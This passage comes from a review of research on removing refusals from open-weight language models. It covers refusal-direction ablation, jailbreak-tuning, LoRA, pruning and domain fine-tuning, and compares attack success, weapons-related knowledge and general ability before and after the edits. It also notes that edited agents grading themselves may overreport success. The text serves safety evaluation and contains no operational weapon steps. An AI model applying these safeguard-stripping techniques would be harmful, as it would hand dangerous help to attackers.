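| | Direction removed | 9.9 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 98.6 |
| | Jailbreak-tuned | 24.9 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | Original | 81.2 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 80.5 |
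| | Direction removed | 70.6 | 77.5 | 88.5 | 81.9 |
| | Jailbreak-tuned | 34.8 | 49.5 | 45.6 | 60.1 |

Removing the refusal direction raised attack success in all twelve jailbreak comparisons and for all six models on the cyberattack requests. Jailbreak-tuning lowered it in six of the twelve comparisons, once by only 0.2 percentage points, and for three of the six models on the cyberattack requests. Across the twelve comparisons, jailbreaks by the original models succeeded 56% of the time on average, compared with 67% after removing the direction and 53% after jailbreak-tuning.

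Jailbreak-tuning also damaged general ability more, cutting performance on seven general tests by an average of 13.4%, compared with 2.2% for removing the direction. Halloran concludes that removing the direction is by far the more dangerous method. His results support this for the versions he made, but they are harder to interpret than they appear from the averages.

The scores on cyberattack requests often had little room to rise. The original Llama already gave helpful answers to 98.1% of them, although it refused 98.4% of the StrongREJECT questions. It evidently seldom refused the cyberattack requests, so a half-point change after the edit is not evidence that removing refusals made any further abilities available.

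Only two models improved much on this test. Qwen3 4B rose from 67.7% to 98.0% with the direction removed and to 97.8% with jailbreak-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 59.0% to 82.4% and 82.3%. The two methods are very different but produced almost identical scores. The simplest explanation is that both removed the same obstacle and exposed an ability the model already had. This is fairly good evidence for transfer, although GPT-4o only read the answers and nobody carried out an attack.

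Halloran measured refusals on StrongREJECT but didn't report how often the models refused the jailbreak task itself, so the jailbreak results don't separate willingness from skill. Removing the direction might have raised success mainly by making the models try more often.

Removing the direction from Llama cut its refusals from 98.4% to 9.9%, but the jailbreaks it wrote succeeded only 3.4 percentage points more often against one target and 5.5 points more often against the other. Safety training had not stopped the unedited model from writing jailbreaks nearly as well.

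Jailbreak-tuning cut the smaller reasoning model's refusals by more than half, but its attack success also fell, by 18 points against Llama and 29 against Qwen. The model had apparently become more willing but less capable, so judging the danger by its refusal rate alone would have wrongly suggested that the danger had increased.

### Whether LoRA caused the damage

The lost ability may be due to the way Halloran used LoRA. The harmless 98% of his training data came from a data set for completing passages from books, which is poor training for following instructions, and the models went through it several times. Llama's score on a test of instruction following fell from 79.9 to 30.9, while its MMLU score fell only from 68.3 to 58.1. The share of its summaries containing factual errors rose from 54.7% to 96.7%.

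A model that has become bad at following instructions will probably do poorly on attack tasks, however it lost its refusals. The study didn't include a control trained only on the book passages, which would have shown how much of the damage they caused.

Other studies found much less damage from LoRA. The 2023 study of Llama 2-Chat 70B found no loss on MMLU. In *Ablating Safety*, small Qwen models' score on general tasks rose from 0.74 to 0.80 after LoRA training to suppress refusals. Even in Halloran's results, the largest gain came from jailbreak-tuning, which raised Qwen2.5 14B's success rate against the Qwen target from 37.2% to 78.0%. Removing the model's refusal direction instead raised it to 46.2%.

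Removing the direction also lowered general performance by more than 5% in two of the three reasoning models. Halloran's results are good evidence that a single round of jailbreak-tuning damaged these models more than a single edit did, but they don't establish a general rule about LoRA.

Halloran also tried to undo the effect of the edit by training the edited models on 243,000 harmless examples of instructions and answers. Their refusals partly returned, and jailbreaks succeeded less often. The paper gives the average drop in success as 37.5% in one place and 45.3% in another. On the cyberattack requests, half of the models became less helpful and the other half became more helpful.

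This drop may have occurred because the models declined more of the attacks, since their refusals returned at the same time and their general abilities changed little. It therefore doesn't show that they had lost the skill. A simple check would be to remove the refusal direction a second time. If attack success returned to its earlier level, that would show the models had kept the skill.

The recovery of refusals is compatible with the earlier finding that harmless training weakens them, because those experiments started with models that refused most harmful requests, while these models had already lost many of their refusals. The training offers little protection for an open-weight model, since whoever removed the refusals also decides whether to train it further.

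### The effect of model size

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested a much wider range of model sizes. They removed refusals from Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion, then estimated how much dangerous help each could give.

They had no safe way to publish realistic weapons questions with expert answers, so they measured two things separately. Compliance was the share of 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answered instead of refusing. Accuracy was its score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in the unlearning studies. They multiplied the two to estimate what they call effective dangerous capabilities:

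effective dangerous capabilities = compliance × accuracy

The safety gap is this product after the removal minus the same product before it. The table shows the biology results for Llama models before and after LoRA training on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

| Llama model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, 1B | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 0.01 → 0.33 |
| 3.2, 3B | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 0.02 → 0.47 |
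| 3.1, 8B | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.00 → 0.53 |
| 3.3, 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 0.15 → 0.64 |
| 3.1, 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 |

Removing the safety training hardly changed accuracy, partly because of the test's design, which took the most probable answer letter as the model's answer, as in the unlearning studies. Safety training had not taught these Llama models to avoid the correct letters, as it had with one model in those studies, so their scores before the removal are a reasonable estimate of their knowledge.

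With safety training removed, the product of accuracy and compliance was twice as high for the largest model as for the smallest. Accuracy was 1.49 times as high and compliance 1.38 times as high, so greater knowledge accounts for only slightly more than half of the increase. The rest arose because the same 51 examples made the larger models comply more often.

But accuracy understates the growth in knowledge because it includes lucky guesses. The guessing formula used earlier gives the share of questions answered correctly without guessing as 43% for the 1B model and 80% for the 405B model.

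Most of the original models scored close to zero at every size because they refused nearly everything. A developer who tested only those models would have seen almost no increase in danger from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, even though the ability of the models with refusals removed doubled over that range.

The gap widens with model size overall, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but it narrowed from 0.53 in the 8B model to 0.49 in the 70B model because the original 70B model complied with more of the questions. The earlier Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39% of them, which left a gap of only 0.34. A model with a narrower gap can still be more dangerous both before and after its safety training is removed.

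In the Qwen models, the gap widened for a different reason. It grew from 0.10 in the 1.5B model to 0.65 in the 72B model, and about 60% of that growth came from the larger original model refusing more. The original 1.5B model complied with 75% of the biology questions, and the original 72B model with only 21%. The rest of the growth came from the product with the refusal direction removed, which rose from 0.60 to 0.82. The product after the removal is therefore more useful than the gap for judging what an attacker could get.

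The 51 harmful examples had some overlap with the biology questions in the test. Dombrowski and colleagues say their subjects included market manipulation, assassination and biological attacks on the environment. Two other versions of the 8B model avoid this problem because neither was trained on harmful answers. Removing the model's refusal direction, which involved no training on answers, raised compliance to 98%. Training it on 50 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, raised compliance to 74%. Accuracy was 74% in both versions, so neither can have got its knowledge of biology from the process that removed its safety training.

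These results are strong evidence that the model becomes willing to help with harmful tasks it wasn't trained on, and that it keeps its knowledge. It is less certain whether the model can use that knowledge in an attack, because willingness and knowledge were measured on different questions. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.68, but this doesn't mean that the model would answer 68% of dangerous questions correctly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* notes that its estimate will be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on the fairly harmless ones in WMDP.

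A separate test with 100 trivia questions showed damage that did not appear in the multiple-choice scores. Training on the 51 harmful examples lowered the 8B model's quality score from 93% to 70%, while removing the refusal direction lowered it only to 92%. The loss was much smaller in the 405B model, which fell from 97% to 92%, than in the 1B model, which fell from 80% to 58%.

Larger models may tolerate this kind of training better. That would help explain why LoRA badly damaged Halloran's models, none of which had more than 14 billion parameters, but did little damage to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. But Dombrowski and colleagues also used gentler training settings for their largest models, so size may not be the only reason.

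Model size should matter more for difficult attacks than for quizzes. The smallest Qwen2.5-Coder model failed at most of the code-rewriting task even after it stopped refusing. Lermen and colleagues found no difference between their two edited agents, but both completed nearly every task, so the test couldn't have detected a large model's advantage.

### Harmless tasks as a check

David and Gervais included ordinary coding tasks in their comparison of official and less restricted security agents, described earlier. They would conclude that safety training suppresses security skill only if four conditions held:

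1. The less restricted model succeeds at more security tasks.
2. The official model refuses more often, or more often leaves out steps that look dangerous.
3. Its failures occur at steps specific to security work, and aren't general trouble with planning or tools.
4. Ordinary coding tasks don't show a similar difference.

No pair of models met all four criteria. The table gives success rates for the official and less restricted versions. The simple tasks involved finding ordinary bugs and formatting mistakes, and the standard tasks were small repairs like those in common coding tests.

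| Model | Security tasks | Simple coding | Standard coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% → 14.0% | 0% → 40.0% | 0% → 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0% → 10.7% | 0% → 51.7% | 0% → 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% → 2.0% | 0% → 0% | 2.5% → 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% → 0% | 1.7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Both Gemma models gained more on ordinary coding than on security. The official versions' scores of zero are suspicious, because a modern model with about 30 billion parameters should be able to fix at least a few simple bugs. The official versions may have worked badly with the test software.

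Under a strict version of the software, the official 31B model failed all 50 of its runs by misusing the tools, while the less restricted model failed this way once. David and Gervais then added automatic corrections for common mistakes. This eliminated the tool failures, but the official model still never succeeded, so tool misuse can't fully explain its results.

The less restricted Gemma models improved at finding flaws, checking whether an attacker could reach them and writing reports. Neither version succeeded at showing that a flaw could be triggered or at verifying a repair. An attacker has to trigger a flaw to exploit it, so the gains on the easier tasks, even if real, would leave out an important step.

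*Ablating Safety* used written security tasks instead of agents. Removing the refusal direction produced a small gain of 0.04, compared with 0.01 for removing a random direction. The models had originally refused only 17% of these tasks, so removing refusals could reveal little hidden ability. The small gain is therefore weak evidence against transfer on tasks that models normally refuse.

Removing a model's refusal direction can also change its behavior on harmless tasks that it never refused. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had Gemma and Qwen models bet on whether a market would rise or fall. The original models made 10,800 decisions without refusing. The versions without a refusal direction bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, but were no better at forecasting.

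An edited agent might similarly attempt more tasks, or report success more readily, because the edit made it more optimistic. This would be a particular problem when agents grade their own work, as some did in the 28-task study. Including harmless tasks that the agents also grade themselves would help detect this optimism, since unjustified reports of success should increase on those tasks too.

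## What training on the harmful domain adds

An attacker who has removed a model's refusals can then train it on the harmful subject. If the training is good, the improvement indicates how much more a determined attacker could get from the model than by removing its refusals alone.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared these two steps in August 2025, before the company released gpt-oss-120b. They tested the ordinary model, a version with only its refusals removed, and versions that had also been trained in biology or cybersecurity. All came from a near-final copy of the model with about the same abilities as the released one.

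### The assumed attacker and the comparison models

OpenAI's researchers assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a similar model from scratch. They trained the model with the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so few real attackers would have had better tools. Assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

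The upper reference point was o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, it was presumably below that level too.

Wallace and colleagues also compared it with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. A new model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already available. But they acknowledge that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one looks like a small step. They also didn't fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from them.

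METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. One of its 17 recommendations was to report which failures were refusals and which were due to a lack of ability. The published study includes results for a version of the model with only its refusals removed, so readers can separate the two.

METR's review was narrow, and OpenAI had a right to approve what METR published. The review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and then releases the new weights, which would let people benefit from expensive training they could never have done themselves. OpenAI also told METR that it had set internal thresholds for the "High" level in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't check how OpenAI got from the models' scores to its verdict, though they can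 compare the scores with each other.

### Biology

The study's main biology results come from four tests. The first consists of long-form questions about the process of creating a biological threat, and a language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics. The second is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the kind people usually get from working in a field rather than from reading. In the other two, the model reads about a laboratory procedure that went wrong and has to say how to fix it. One uses published procedures, and the other unpublished ones that scientists wrote down from their own work.

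These are the scores that Wallace and colleagues found, in percent. Each row adds something to the row above it.

| Version of gpt-oss-120b | Long-form questions | Tacit knowledge | Published procedures | Unpublished procedures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Web browsing added | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Biology data added | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |

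On the long-form questions, which the ordinary model refused, removing the refusals added 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained, or 87%. Browsing added 4.4 points, and training on the biology data added 4.6. As in the invented example earlier, these shares depend on the order of the steps.

Removing the safety training might itself have taught the model some biology. OpenAI rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts, and the study doesn't list their subjects. The other three tests are mostly harmless, and the ordinary model seldom refused their questions. If the removal had taught the model much biology, its scores on those tests should have gone up, but they changed by −1.0, −4.0 and +0.7 points. The model must therefore have had almost all of its ability to answer the long-form questions before the removal.

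On the tacit-knowledge test, browsing added 8.4 points and the biology data added only 0.3. The four versions don't show how much of the browsing gain came from having a browser and how much came from training the model to use it better. The ordinary gpt-oss could already use a browser, so an attacker could probably get part of this gain without any training by connecting the model to the web.

Training on the biology data did little to improve the model's answers about laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had aimed some of the data at this weakness. At METR's suggestion, the researchers trained the model on procedures into which o3 had inserted errors. The final version scored only 1.7 percentage points above the ordinary model on the published procedures, or about two more correct answers out of 108. On the unpublished procedures, it scored 2.7 points higher, or between one and two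 more correct answers out of 52.

Human experts did much better. According to OpenAI's model card, the median expert scored 42% on the published procedures, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4% on the unpublished ones. This skill may be hard to learn from text, or OpenAI may have had too little good data. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from better training.

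Results were similar on four further tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio. The version with only its refusals removed averaged about 45%, the version with browsing about 48%, and the version with biology data about 47%. These differences are small for tests with as few as 70 questions. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing.

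The rival models also refused some of the long-form questions, so the researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers. Without fine-tuning or browsing, Kimi K2 scored 66.6%, DeepSeek R1 74.4% and Qwen3 76.8%. OpenAI's full biology training brought gpt-oss to about the level these models had reached through their developers' ordinary training.

A helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 72.0% on the long-form questions, so that test may not separate strong models well. But on the published procedures, o3 scored 39.2%, 11 points more than the fully trained gpt-oss. Training gpt-oss in biology added 2.6 points on that test, so using a stronger model made a bigger difference.

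### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also reduced the amount of biology in gpt-oss's pretraining by cutting several data sets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues tested the effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model without this reduction. The two did about equally well on general tests, and also on biology after the same training to remove refusals, so the reduction made no visible difference.

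This is weak evidence about data filtering in general, because halving a data set removes few of the facts that appear in several documents. *Deep Ignorance* found that removing nearly all the hazardous biology had a much larger effect. The two OpenAI models may also have differed in other ways that offset the missing data.

The researchers suggest that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That seems reasonable for ordinary biology but is less clear for the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out. The researchers list restoring those documents as one way an attacker might do better than they did.

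### Cybersecurity

On the cybersecurity tests, by contrast, the ordinary gpt-oss never refused, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores. Any improvement had to come from something else.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text, often by exploiting a flaw in a program. The training challenges were at high school or college level or had no assigned level. The researchers saved the professional-level challenges for the final test. They blocked websites with solutions so the model couldn't look up the answers.

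The training seemed to help slightly on the professional challenges, but the gain was within the error bars. OpenAI's card puts the trained model 3 percentage points below o3. The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must carry out a series of connected steps. Every model scored 0% on these unless it received hints.

Several other methods each added no more than four percentage points. Training gpt-oss to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions didn't help, and having it choose among several possible next steps helped only a little. Browsing also helped little. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

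An attacker could also simply let the model try again and again. To estimate how far this would get, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of challenges solved at least once in k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If the attempts were independent, α would be 1. With a hypothetical p of 10%, ten independent attempts would solve 65% of challenges. If α were 0.5, the same ten attempts would solve only 28%, because many of them would fail in the same way.

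By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, misused tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on approaches that were working. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, and training on a few hundred puzzles didn't correct these general weaknesses.

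However, the puzzles were a limited form of training. They covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The version of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security data solved more of the company's tasks than the released version, which suggests that more security training can help. The gpt-oss result shows only that training on these puzzles added little to that model.

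These scores are now out of date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, dates the first successes on expert-level cyber tasks to 2025, and in 2026 leading models broke through entire simulated company networks without help. The cause of the failures is still informative. If gpt-oss failed because its general agent skills were weak, then a later model with better ones should also be better at hacking, even if the attacker gives it no security training.

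### Harmless training from a nearby field

OpenAI's extra training had small effects on a model that was already strong for its size. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains in other models. They started with published versions of open-weight models with refusals already removed. They then trained these models on harmless material that a stronger closed model had written in a field close to the harmful one, and tested them on eight weapons-related tasks.

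The models already complied before this training, so greater willingness is unlikely to explain the improvement. The researchers removed the most hazardous items from the training material and kept answer length roughly constant, because graders tend to prefer longer answers.

They measured how much of the gap to a stronger, unrestricted model the training closed:

share of gap recovered = (score after training − score before) / (stronger model's score − score before)

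If a model scored 20 before training and 40 afterward, and the stronger model scored 70, training would have closed 20 of the 50 points between them, or 40% of the gap. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 closed about 39% of its gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So an attacker could get more from Llama than removing refusals had brought out, and didn't need harmful examples to do it.

Training on directly harmful material produced much larger gains on the harmful task than training on material from more distant fields, such as general science or engineering.

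The same formula makes OpenAI's results easier to compare. On the published laboratory procedures, gpt-oss with browsing was 13.6 points behind o3, and training on biology data recovered 2.6 of those points, or 19%. On the unpublished procedures, it recovered 1.1 of 7.6 points, or 14%. But each gain amounts to three questions or fewer, so both could easily be due to chance. In cybersecurity, the trained gpt-oss finished only 3 points behind o3 on the professional challenges, a gap so small that recovering even 40% of it would be hard to distinguish from chance.

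It isn't clear how much Llama learned from the harmless material and how much the material brought out skill Llama already had. The gains grew with the amount of training material, which suggests that Llama was learning, since a single example was often enough to unlock a hidden skill in the password experiments. The gains also grew with the ability of the model that wrote the material, but that fits either explanation, because the password-locked models also recovered less when the example answers were poor.

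If the material taught Llama a new skill, the training did not include using that skill for harm. This case falls between transfer and task-specific training as defined earlier. A developer therefore can't judge how dangerous a fine-tuned model is just by checking its training data for harmful requests.

### Graders that miss mistakes

To measure such gains, researchers need to judge whether a long technical answer is correct. A common scoring method, which counts how many technical keywords from a prepared list appear in the answer, is bad at this. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared it with their own method, in which a language model checks each part of an answer against reference answers.

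One test of the scoring methods was whether scores fell after a model inserted realistic mistakes into good answers. Keyword scoring caught 10.5% of the mistakes and comparison scoring caught 50.9%. In a second test, human experts judged 120 pairs of answers. Comparison scoring agreed with the experts 88% of the time and keyword scoring 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have agreed 72% of the time, so keyword scoring was hardly better than choosing by length.

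Another check used published, expert-verified procedures on harmless subjects. The published procedures contained about 40% of the keywords, the same as Llama's answers, while Claude's answers contained 82%. Comparison scoring ranked the published procedures first, with 4.6 out of 8, ahead of Claude's answers with 2.6 and Llama's with 0.8.

The keywords came from answers by strong language models, so a high score partly means that an answer resembles what such a model would write. This is a serious problem if the training material also comes from a strong model, because the trained model could pick up that model's vocabulary and score higher without giving more accurate instructions.

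Comparison scoring is clearly better, but it still missed about half of the planted mistakes. In a task where one wrong detail ruins the result, a good score from either method may make a model look more dangerous than it is.

OpenAI's long-form biology test used rubrics too, though the company checked its automatic grader against a biosecurity expert. With its refusals removed, gpt-oss scored 62.5% on that test, far above the estimated expert level of 20%, yet it did much worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures. The long-form test may reward mentioning many relevant details. The jump from zero is still good evidence that the model could already write answers it had been refusing to give, but much weaker evidence that those answers would work in a laboratory.

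### When removing refusals is enough

Removing a model's refusals gives an attacker most of the help the model can offer if the model normally refuses the task and its ordinary training has already made it good at that kind of work. Both conditions held for the long-form biology questions. But gpt-oss attempted the hacking puzzles even before its refusals were removed, and it failed them for reasons other than refusal.

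Further training is more useful when a model is willing but much less capable than other models, and when the attacker can get good training material from the same field or a closely related one. Llama 3.3 was in this position. Switching to a stronger open-weight model may be easier, however, as o3's large lead over the trained gpt-oss on laboratory procedures suggests. In that case, further training is worthwhile mainly if no stronger model is available.

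Web browsing gives a model information without changing its weights. It raised gpt-oss's score on the tacit-knowledge test more than training on the biology data did, and its scores on the other three tests by about as much. A developer who removes a model's refusals but tests it without web access could therefore underestimate how much it would help even an unskilled attacker.

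## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers have also looked inside models for the weights and activity that produce refusals. These may explain why a small change has such wide effects. For example, training on a single request for misinformation made models comply with many unrelated kinds of request.

A common explanation is that safety training leaves a model's abilities intact and adds a small mechanism that limits their use. On this account, refusals of every kind depend on roughly the same small part of the network, so disabling that part would let the model use all its abilities for harmful tasks, including abilities the attacker never thought about.

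If this is right, one change should stop refusals on all subjects and leave ordinary abilities intact, and strengthening the control should make the model refuse harmless requests.

### One direction behind many refusals

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 fits all three predictions fairly well. When they added it to a Gemma model's internal activity, the model refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Some jailbreaks seem to act on the same direction. In a small Qwen model, a string of text that overcame refusals also strongly suppressed it.

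However, the edited models consistently lost some accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The loss was 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points for the largest model in each of five families. Arditi and colleagues note that the test covers subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to what models refuse to discuss.

The edited Llama 2 models could still refuse. With Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of the requests in one test, compared with 62.9% without the prompt. An attacker can leave the prompt out, but the result shows that removing one direction did not remove every way the model could refuse.

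Later work found that the same direction affects refusal in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages. The unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied with 1.9% of the requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing a direction calculated only from English requests greatly increased compliance in the other languages. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked too, and compliance generally approached or exceeded 90% across languages.

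The refusal directions for different languages were nearly parallel, so removing one removes most of the others. This helps explain the earlier finding that fine-tuning on English examples also removed refusals in Chinese and French. The models refused less in some languages to begin with because they separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in those languages, which gave the shared refusal mechanism a weaker signal.

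### The same edit in a 320-billion-parameter model

Until recently, the evidence for a single direction came from models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, tested the idea on GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with 320 billion. It is a mixture of experts, meaning most of its layers contain many small networks and use only a few for each token. The researchers work for the company that published the edited model, so they have an interest in showing that it works well.

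The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model refused, according to another language model.

| Set of requests | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MaliciousInstruct | 97.0% | 8.0% |
| AdvBench | 97.0% | 13.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 94.0% | 15.0% |
| HarmBench | 92.0% | 16.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 99.3% | 38.0% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0% | 48.0% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 51.3% | 10.0% |

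All the AdvBench requests in this test had also been used to find the direction. The edit worked about as well on other AdvBench requests, reducing refusals from 99.0% to 15.2%. Removing a random direction instead had almost no effect on refusals.

Shi and colleagues found no clear change in ability on four tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics, for instance, went from 93.3% to 94.0%. But the tests had only 150 to 500 questions each, and the margin of error on MMLU is wide enough to include a loss of up to 3.7 points. None of the tests measured how well the model did a harmful task.

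The remaining refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. In the StrongREJECT questions, the edited model still refused 62% of requests about violence, 50% about sexual content and 48% about hate, but only 15% about illegal goods and services. Removing up to 12 directions calculated from the most resistant subjects still left at least 20% of those refusals in place. In HarmBench, the edited model refused none of the 31 requests about cybercrime, so an average over all subjects would understate how completely the edit removed refusals of hacking requests.

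The direction is a single line in the model's internal space, but many parts of the network write to it. Shi and colleagues divided those parts into three groups. Editing each group alone lowered the refusal rate by 1.6, 3.9 and 14.8 percentage points, a total of 20.3, while editing all three together lowered it by 77.6. The groups therefore appear to be redundant, with each able to produce much of the refusal signal when the others can't.

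### More than one kind of refusal

Other researchers have found that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of unclear requests. The directions for these kinds differ, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on how often it refused. The researchers attribute this to a shared core that produces refusals, along with features for each category that mostly affect the style of the refusal.

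*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, reviews two further complications. Wollschläger and coauthors found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and coauthors found separate directions for judging a request harmful and for refusing it, so a jailbroken model may still represent the request as harmful while it complies.

A model that says it won't answer and one that says it doesn't know also have a lot in common internally. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared closely matched questions, such as a request for the phone number of a real person and one for the number of a person who doesn't exist. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 where they matched best. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions.)

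This overlap could cause a model to make more mistakes even if it has lost no knowledge. If removing the refusal direction also makes the model less likely to answer "I don't know", it may guess during a long task when it should look for information.

### The weights behind refusals

A direction describes a model's activity, so it doesn't by itself show which weights matter. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama 2 chat models that were important for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Setting these weights to zero, fewer than 3% of the total, raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%.

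The drop in raw accuracy understates the loss of general ability. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Three of the tests offer two options per question and the other three usually offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove more than a third of the accuracy above chance.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusals without sparing those needed for ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Refusing and answering evidently share many weights. Some overlap is expected, because the model has to understand a request before it can refuse it.

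Removing low-rank components, the kind of change LoRA can make, reduced refusals with less damage to general ability. In one case, the model complied with 71% of harmful requests and kept its original accuracy of 58%. This helps explain why a small adapter can switch off refusals.

Wei and colleagues also froze the weights that mattered most for refusals and then fine-tuned the model on harmless examples. If fine-tuning worked by damaging those weights, freezing them should have protected the model. With 100 examples, compliance was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with about two thirds of the weights frozen. Freezing helped more with only ten examples, cutting compliance from 53% to 23%. They explain that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original refusal mechanism, so two models that no longer refuse may differ considerably inside.

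### Weights that harmful answers depend on

If safety training only adds a control, a model should write harmful answers with the same weights it uses for other answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that this is only partly true. The researchers looked for weights that help a model produce a harmful answer after its refusals have been overcome, then removed them.

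To score the weights, they used harmful requests x and harmful answers y that the same model had written with its refusals removed. The loss measures how unlikely the model finds the answer:

L = −log p(y | x)

The score of a weight W is

score = W × ∂L/∂W

where ∂L/∂W is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases. Setting W to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by roughly −W × ∂L/∂W, which is the score with its sign reversed. A negative score means that removing the weight would make the harmful answer less likely.

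Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the loss falls at a rate of 0.2 as the weight increases. The score is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. Removing the weight would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the answer about 10% less likely. (These numbers are invented, and a single weight in a real model usually has a far smaller effect.)

Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over 412 harmful requests. They also scored the weights on ordinary instructions and left alone any that were important for those. They then set the remaining weights with the most negative average scores to zero. These made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for one large matrix in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has more parameters than that.

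To get past refusals, the researchers began a harmful answer and let the model continue it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.55 on the StrongREJECT scale before the removal and 0.04 after it. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64%, and its average on a set of reasoning tests fell from 63% to 58%. Instruction following declined most, partly because the model now refused too much.

Some of the fall in harmful answers came from these new refusals, so the researchers also removed the model's ability to refuse. On a separate set of requests, Llama's score then fell from 0.67 to 0.35, which left about half of the measured harmfulness. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 0.13 and a 32-billion-parameter one at 0.46. The models often produced repetitive or meaningless text instead of refusing or helping.

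Several controls make it unlikely that this was general damage. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing the weights with the next-highest scores reduced harmful answers less than removing the top-scoring ones. When the researchers instead removed weights important for factual knowledge, harmful answers and factual accuracy declined together, so the method doesn't cleanly separate every ability from the rest.

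Orgad and colleagues then tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same weights. They scored weights using requests from one category, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as privacy violations. They left out requests that belong to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. They checked the categories by hand and tested the models with refusals removed.

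Removing the weights identified using one category of harmful request substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the other categories. For example, removing the weights identified using malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets of weights for different harms overlapped considerably, but they barely overlapped with the set for trivia questions. This is the reverse of the refusal tests on omitted categories, because here the ability to give harmful answers declined across categories.

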